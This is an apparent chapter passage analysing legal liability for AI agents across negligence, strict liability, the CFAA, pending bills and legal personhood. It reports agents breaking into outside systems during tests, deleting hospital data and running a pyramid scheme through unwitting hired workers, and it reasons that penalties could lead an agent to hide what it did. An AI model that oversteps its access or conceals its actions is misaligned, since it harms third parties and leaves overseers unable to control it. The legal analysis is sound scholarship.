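Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system. Calo thinks negligence law can push companies towards better practices, as it has in computer security, although standards of reasonable care for AI are only beginning to form.

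In the easier version of the hospital case, the developer could expect its agent to destroy valuable data about five times a year. Suppose each loss costs a hospital $200,000, and keeping deleted files for 30 days would cost the developer $300,000 a year and prevent four of the five losses.

| Rule | Developer's yearly cost without the precaution | Developer's yearly cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
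| Negligence, if every hospital can prove carelessness | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Negligence, if one hospital in five can prove it | $200,000 | $300,000 |

In the first two rows, the developer saves money by taking the precaution. The developer pays for the one remaining loss under strict liability, while the hospital pays for it under negligence. Since the agent does 10,000 jobs a year, the developer could cover that loss by adding $20 to the price of each job.

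In the last row, the developer saves money by being careless. With these figures, negligence law encourages the precaution only if more than 30% of the hospitals can prove their case. The argument for strict liability is therefore strongest where carelessness is hard to prove, as it often is when the developer holds the logs and test results.

The law can make proof easier without making developers strictly liable. Drexel law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts do not always need to know what happened inside an AI system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. This would work less well for the hospital, because even a careful developer's agent would destroy data about once a year, so a court could not tell from the deletion alone whether the developer had been careless. But it could ask whether the developer had kept deleted files,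 which is fairly easy to find out.

Strict liability also has drawbacks. The extra $20 might discourage some hospitals from using an agent that saves them money overall, which is one reason to consider whether a product is socially useful. Strict liability could also make developers pay for customers' mistakes, such as giving an agent access to files it does not need. Courts could address this by reducing compensation when the customer was careless. It is harder to keep the higher price from discouraging hospitals, although under negligence they bear the same $200,000 loss without seeing it in the price.

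Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland expects conflict over who pays. On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm their agents cause.

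Third parties have the most to gain from such a law. A user or deployer usually has a contract with the developer. The stranger at the gym had no contract with Anthropic, and Hugging Face was not suing as OpenAI's customer when it asked for compensation. A law could make suing easier by removing the need to prove fault, by presuming fault, or by stating that developers owe outsiders a duty of care. Only the first would be strict liability. For now, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still sees essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers.

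### Who pays when the model is open

Many businesses build agents on open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. Suppose a delivery company downloads one, adds tools and instructions, and runs the agent on a cloud provider's computers. The agent then breaks into a competitor's booking system and shuts it down for a week.

The delivery company is the most likely to pay damages, because it chose the model, decided what the agent could access and could have monitored it. The model's developer might also be negligent if it knew the model tended to break into systems and released it without a warning. The developer could argue, however, that the delivery company had removed safeguards or given the agent an unsuitable task. The cloud provider probably has the strongest defence of the three, unless it ignored signs of the attack.

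In California, AB 316 would stop the delivery company and the model's developer from arguing that the agent had acted alone. The cloud provider might argue that it only rented out computers and so had not "developed, modified, or used" the AI. Each could still blame the others. California generally keeps joint liability for financial losses, so a competitor could collect its whole loss from a wealthy developer whose share of the fault was 10%. Developers of open models therefore have reason to worry about even a small share of fault, particularly when the businesses that use their models have little money.

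If the competitor were in the EU, it could not claim under the new Directive, which allows claims by individuals but not companies. If Ana's agent ran on an open-weight model, she could sue the business that built the agent, which is liable for defective components it chose to include. She might also be able to sue the model's developer, depending on how it had supplied the model. The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. When a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the recitals hold the manufacturer liable rather than the people who wrote the software.

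This exception clearly protects a volunteer who publishes a small model as a hobby, but it may not protect a large company that gives its model away to attract customers for its paid services. The Directive treats a free product as commercial if the company supplies it in the course of business, but under the recitals, putting open-source software in a public repository does not normally count as supplying it.

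Some open-weight models may not qualify as open source. The recitals describe open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, modify and redistribute. A model might not meet that description if its developer publishes the parameters but keeps the training code secret, or forbids some uses in the licence. Ana could then have a claim against the developer as well as the business that built her agent, if she could show that the model itself was defective.

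## Crimes no person intended and software as a legal person

The delivery company whose agent broke into a competitor's booking system might have to pay damages even though nobody there wanted the attack. Convicting anyone of a crime would be harder, because most serious crimes require both a prohibited act (*actus reus*) and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*). The software carried out the act, but the law does not treat software as having a mind, and the people involved did not intend to break into anything.

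In October 2026, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an AI agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that existing law might leave nobody liable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Because negligence does not require intention, this worry applies in civil law mainly when everyone took reasonable care, but in criminal law it can apply even when someone was badly careless.

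### What the US hacking law requires

Criminal lawyers distinguish several mental states. Roughly, a person causes harm intentionally if that is their aim, and knowingly if they are practically certain of it. Recklessness, which requires awareness of the risk, and negligence, which does not, are less serious. A few offences, such as polluting controlled waters under English law, require none of these.

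The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which dates from the 1980s. Four of the offences in its text (govinfo, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*) are especially relevant to AI agents.

| Offence | Mental state for the access or transmission | Mental state for the damage | Longest usual prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information through unauthorised access | Intentional | No damage required | 1 year, or 5 in some cases, such as when the motive was financial gain |
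| Sending a program or command that causes damage | Knowing | Intentional | 10 years, if the harm is serious enough, such as losses of $5,000 |
| Causing damage through unauthorised access | Intentional | Reckless | 5 years, under the same condition |
| Causing damage and loss through unauthorised access | Intentional | None | 1 year |

Each offence requires someone to have acted intentionally or knowingly. The last two require an intentional entry, even if nobody wanted the damage. OpenAI's staff intended to run a hacking test, but as far as anyone has shown, none of them intended the company's agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

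The US Department of Justice's charging policy for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, last updated in 2022, adds that prosecutors will not charge someone with unauthorised access unless that person knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. The department could relax this policy, but only Congress can remove the word "intentionally" from the Act.

An agent can do something wrong that would not be a crime if a person did it. Under the same policy, prosecutors can charge a customer who gets into someone else's account on a website only if the site's code, and not just its terms of service, keeps the accounts apart. The gym's booking site let one customer cancel another's place, so even a person who did what Andrew's assistant did might not be charged in the United States.

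Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that the published accounts of the attack on Hugging Face would read like an indictment and a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). If employees had carried out the attack partly to benefit the company, a US court could generally have treated their crime as the company's too. But software is not an employee, so the court has no guilty state of mind to attribute to OpenAI.

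Ohm's substitution does not always produce a guilty employee. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. A human tester who believed the same thing might have thought the targets were part of the exercise, and so would have lacked criminal intent too. The blame would most likely fall on whoever set up the test.

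### Whether carelessness can replace intention

The lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest in *AI Gone Rogue* that the CFAA's offence of recklessly causing damage could already apply to careless companies. They argue that a company may be disregarding a known risk if it turns off a capable model's safeguards, tells the model to exploit software flaws and leaves it some connection to the internet. That may well be reckless, but recklessness is enough only for the damage. The prosecution would still have to prove that the company intentionally accessed the victim's computer.

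Cohen and colleagues rely partly on two earlier cases. In 1991, an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In 2021, a court found that a claim against Porsche adequately alleged intent under the CFAA, after a remote software update caused damage the company had not intended. These cases show that a defendant need not control every step or want the damage. However, Morris released his program to enter other people's computers and Porsche sent its update on purpose, whereas nobody at OpenAI gave a comparable order.

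Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents did this could claim not to have known they might. After several such incidents, Kajunju argues, a company acts at least knowingly if it happens again. But knowing that agents sometimes break into computers differs from knowing that a particular test will lead to a break-in. A construction firm that builds enough skyscrapers can be nearly certain that a worker will eventually die, but it does not commit murder when one does. If it ignored the safety rules, it may have been reckless. Repeated incidents are also good evidence that an AI company was reckless, but the access element of the CFAA requires more than recklessness. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the current CFAA for a charge in these cases.

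A court could also look for the guilty mind in the company as a whole. Krook describes an Australian approach called systems intentionality, which treats a company's policies and practices as evidence of its state of mind. If a company had no process for testing its agents, a court might call it reckless even though no single manager was. This would help with the problem of many hands, because prosecutors would not have to find one person who knew everything. But poor testing would not show that the company intended to enter a stranger's computer.

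### When an agent hires people

An agent can also commit a crime through people who do not know they are helping with one. In one of Krook's scenarios, a user asks an agent to make lots of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It uses freelance websites to hire people who register a company, arrange its finances and organise meetings. The user discovers the scheme weeks later and is horrified.

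Criminal law already has a rule for people who unknowingly help with a crime. In an old English case, *Saunders and Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She did not know it was poisoned and gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder. Lawyers call someone in the wife's position an innocent agent, and responsibility passes from the innocent agent to the person who planned the crime.

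In the pyramid scheme, this rule leads from the hired workers to the software, which no court can convict, and then to a user who only wanted money. The workers could be guilty if they knew what the scheme was, and perhaps if they deliberately avoided finding out. But an agent that divides a plan into small, lawful tasks may give each worker no reason to suspect anything.

Krook considers five scenarios: an agent that commits a crime without being told to, a user who orders a crime, an unidentified user, a group of users, and a team of agents. For each, Krook asks whether the user, agent, developer and hired worker would be criminally liable. Only one of the 20 answers is a clear yes, for the user who orders a crime. Nine are no, and ten depend on what the person knew or intended, or on whether they were negligent.

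These numbers make the gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine negative answers are for the software, which Krook assumes cannot be guilty in any scenario. Krook also counts the unidentified user as not liable, although that person may be guilty but hard to find. Only the first scenario, in which no person wanted a crime, clearly fits Weil's warning.

The gap is also wider than Krook suggests when a user orders one crime and the agent commits a worse one. Krook, who mainly discusses UK law, would hold the user liable for the worse crime if the user foresaw that it might happen. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* in 2016, and now treats foresight only as evidence of what a helper intended.

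If the user is anonymous, the hired worker may be the only person the police can identify. Krook notes that the police would then have a strong incentive to find the worker responsible, which could turn the worker into a moral crumple zone. Krook's proposal to make users and hired workers strictly liable for commonly known risks would increase this danger. A worker who sees one harmless-looking task can't easily discover the crime, whereas the developer can test the agent and limit what it does.

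### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Chris Murphy (Democrat, Connecticut) announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. An operator is roughly whoever puts the agent to work, which may be a deployer or a user.

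According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill sets different tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. The article does not make clear whether the operator must know that the agent will cause damage or only that it might. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley spoke of liability for "reckless deployment" before the bill's announcement, which suggests that awareness of a serious risk would be enough.

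A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking, and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so prosecutors would have to prove less about a developer's state of mind than about an operator's. One justification is that a developer can measure what its models can do, while an operator often has to rely on what the developer says.

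The knowledge test would protect few leading developers, because they already test their models for this ability. Trials would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Civil courts decide the same question in negligence claims, but these defendants could get a criminal record. Supporters can reply that companies handling dangerous products already face criminal penalties for carelessness in some areas, such as pollution. That is a reasonable argument for fining a company, but a weaker one for jailing an engineer who overlooked something.

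Murphy has said that executives could face jail. The US and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers, including for conspiracy or attempt. Because the bill would amend the CFAA, it would presumably rely on that Act's fines and prison terms. A company can be fined but not imprisoned, and convicting an executive would require proof of what that executive did and knew. This could be difficult to prove. At OpenAI, for example, some staff saw early warnings, but the leaders handling a related incident did not understand them.

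The bill would also have to deal with a limit on civil claims. The CFAA lets victims sue violators, but it doesn't allow claims under it for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. Unless the bill changes that rule, a developer could argue that a claim about missing safeguards is really about negligent design.

Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill as introduced. The bill is still a proposal and will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

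The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, think existing liability laws work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". An executive order from June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. This may help against criminals who use agents as tools, but an executive order cannot remove the need to prove intention when an agent acts on its own.

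The administration's position is more convincing for compensation than for punishment. Ohm told the senators that state civil law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices could already be used against AI companies, although he also recommended strict liability for developers. As attacks become more common, victims may find it easier to show that they were foreseeable, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The draft CLAIM Act that Wu reported on also concerns civil claims. Stanciuc writes that it would make developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

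Legislators could avoid the question of intention by punishing companies for failing to prevent harm by their AI systems, as Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* proposes. The company would answer for its own failure, so prosecutors would not have to fit the software's behaviour into the definition of a crime. The proposal builds on UK offences that apply when somebody acting for a company commits a crime such as bribery or fraud, unless the company had reasonable procedures to prevent it.

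The proposal would drop the UK offences' requirement that a person committed the underlying crime. With the same defence, the developer that tested its hospital agent thoroughly and kept deleted files for 30 days would probably escape conviction. OpenAI would have to defend its decision not to run its monitoring system on the hacking tests. The trial would therefore focus on which precautions people chose to take.

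### Giving software legal personality

Legislators could instead make the software itself answerable by treating it as a legal person, which is anything that can have rights and duties in its own name. A legal person can, for example, own property, make contracts and defend a lawsuit. Companies are legal persons, although they are not human and have no single mind.

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, who manages property for somebody else's benefit. One objection is that an AI that mismanaged the property could not compensate anyone. Solum replied that it could be insured, like a human trustee. On this view, an AI can have a duty to pay without having feelings or money of its own, as long as somebody insures it.

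The philosopher Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) develops the comparison between AI systems and companies. Both can pursue goals and affect people without being human. List tentatively argues that some AI systems might qualify for limited rights and legal personhood, as companies do. For high-stakes uses, he would allow autonomous systems only if engineers built them to function as moral agents or if an arrangement transferred liability to someone else, which would not require the system to be a person.

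In *AI as Legal Persons* (2025), Claudio Novelli, Luciano Floridi, Giovanni Sartor and Gunther Teubner distinguish the view that legal personhood is a single package of rights and duties from the view that the law can grant those rights and duties separately. A legislature could, for instance, let an AI agent hold a fund to pay for damage without giving it freedom of speech or a right not to be switched off. They also think courts are unlikely to recognise AI systems as legal persons without legislation.

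Limited legal personality for software would be most useful when a victim cannot tell who was at fault. Suppose five companies' agents work together and corrupt a farmer's records. If each agent or the group had an insured fund, the farmer could claim compensation without first finding out which company made the mistake, and the insurers could dispute that later.

Krook discusses a version of this idea that addresses how easily software can be copied. All the agents belonging to one user would form an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which could make contracts, spend money and pay fines. The user could not escape a fine by copying an agent, because the copy would belong to the same A-corp. This depends on reliable identification, and an anonymous user running an open model could avoid registering.

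In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", which would make them responsible for repairing damage they caused. The same resolution suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The Commission did not propose such a status, and in October 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems have no legal personality.

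Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant criticised the idea of making robots legal persons in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They argued that manufacturers could use an electronic person as a shield against liability, and that people harmed by one might have no effective way to hold it to account. In their view, legal personality should be granted mainly to serve human interests, so the law should not recognise robots as persons merely because it can.

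The shield can also affect how much care a company takes. Suppose an agent has a one-in-four chance each year of causing $20 million of damage, and a $2 million precaution would remove the risk.

| Who is liable | Expected yearly payout without the precaution | Is the precaution worth $2 million to the company? |
|---|---|---|
| The company, for the full damage | $5 million | Yes |
| Only the agent, from a $4 million fund that the company provides | $1 million | No |
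| The agent, with $20 million of insurance priced according to the risk | About $5 million, in premiums | Yes |

In the second row, a victim would lose $16 million and the company would save money by leaving out the precaution. Compulsory insurance solves both problems, provided that insurers can estimate the risk and check whether the company has taken the precaution. The company could also remain liable for whatever the fund did not cover. But in either case, the protection would come mainly from the insurance or the company's liability, and the law could require both without making the agent a person, just as it requires drivers to insure their cars without making the cars legal persons.

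A separate legal person with too little money can leave its creditors unpaid, as the International Tin Council did. Several governments had set up the Council to stabilise the price of tin, and in 1985 it ran out of money and left large debts. Four years later, Britain's highest court held that the creditors could not recover the debts from the member governments, because the Council was a separate legal person. An AI agent with a small fund could protect its developer in the same way.

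*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI systems as legal objects, each with at least one identified person or company attached to it. The register would let a victim find a defendant, and the proposed system would check an agent's actions against legal limits as the agent worked. This offers some of the practical benefits of legal personality, such as identification and a way to withdraw authority, without creating a new legal person to take the blame. Blycha and colleagues also argue that companies need such a system before they can insure against strict liability, because otherwise they cannot tell how much risk they have taken on.

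Some US states have ruled out AI personhood by law. Idaho did so in 2022, and North Dakota's legal definition of a person has excluded AI since 2023. A Utah law of 2024 prohibits government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI. These laws prevent a developer from telling a court in those states that its agent is the proper defendant, but they do not make the developer liable. California's AB 316, a law against blaming an AI's autonomy, limits the defence more directly, without settling whether software could be a person.

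A ban on AI personhood may also leave software able to run a company, which is itself a legal person. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that people could set up a US limited liability company, put its decisions under the control of software and then withdraw, leaving the company without human members. It is uncertain whether courts would accept such a company.

### Paying, correcting and blaming

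Proposals to hold software responsible often combine three claims that have different requirements: that software can pay for damage, that penalties or retraining can change what it does, and that it can deserve blame.

To pay, software needs money or insurance, a reliable identity and a legal procedure for collecting from it, but not a mind. Under maritime law, a court can seize a ship and sell it to satisfy a claim, with the ship itself named as the defendant, even though a ship cannot feel responsible. Lawmakers could create a similar procedure now for collecting from an AI agent's fund. The main questions are practical, such as how large the fund should be and whether the company that provided it has to cover any shortfall.

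Correction and deterrence are different ways of changing conduct. In correction, somebody else changes the software. The developer has to find out what went wrong, retrain the model or restrict its permissions, and test whether the change worked. The software does not need to understand why it was changed. Developers already correct software this way, though often with limited success.

Deterrence also requires the software to expect a penalty, give it weight and change its plans accordingly. In the weighted sum for the gym's waiting list, an agent with a harm weight of 0.5 scored displacing the stranger at 0.5 and waiting at 0.2. If it expected a penalty of 0.8 and a 50% chance of being caught, the score for displacement would fall to 0.1 and the agent would wait. But if it could reduce the chance of being caught to 10%, displacement would score 0.42, and the penalty would mainly have given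 it a reason to hide what it did. A developer who can make an agent give weight to penalties might do better to make it give more weight to the harm to the stranger.

Krook doubts that punishment could work on software. If the punishment applies to a single conversation, the user can open another. If it applies to a whole model, it also affects many copies that did nothing wrong. This is a serious objection to punishment but a much weaker one to correction. When a developer fixes a dangerous tendency in a model, the fix should reach every copy, including those that have not yet caused harm, since correction does not have to be deserved.

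Krook also compares AI agents to psychopaths, because they can express remorse without feeling it. This lack of remorse does not matter for payment or correction. A company feels no guilt when it pays a fine, but the fine can still lead its managers to take more care. A penalty would similarly have to affect an agent's later decisions, which is possible without remorse, but that connection would have to be built and tested.

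Blame is the most demanding of the three. Besides meeting the conditions for agency, the software would have to understand moral reasons, be able to act on them and control what it did. It would also have to be the same entity when it was blamed as when it acted. If an agent deletes a hospital's scans and the developer then replaces its model, it is unclear what the hospital could blame, even if the agent keeps its name and notes.

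Philosophers disagree about whether blame also requires consciousness. If punishment has to make the offender suffer, as Sparrow thinks, software that cannot suffer cannot be punished in the full sense. List's comparison with companies suggests that blame doesn't require consciousness, since people blame companies that have none of their own. A critic can reply that a company's decisions come from conscious people, who can feel ashamed of them and change their minds. An AI agent's decisions may not come from any such people, which is why it seemed necessary to blame the agent.

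Even if an AI agent could be blamed for a crime, its developer could still be prosecuted, because criminal law can convict both the person who commits a crime and the person who knowingly helps. If OpenAI's agents had been capable of guilt, prosecutors could have asked what each agent understood when it entered Hugging Face's systems, and they could still have asked why nobody was watching.
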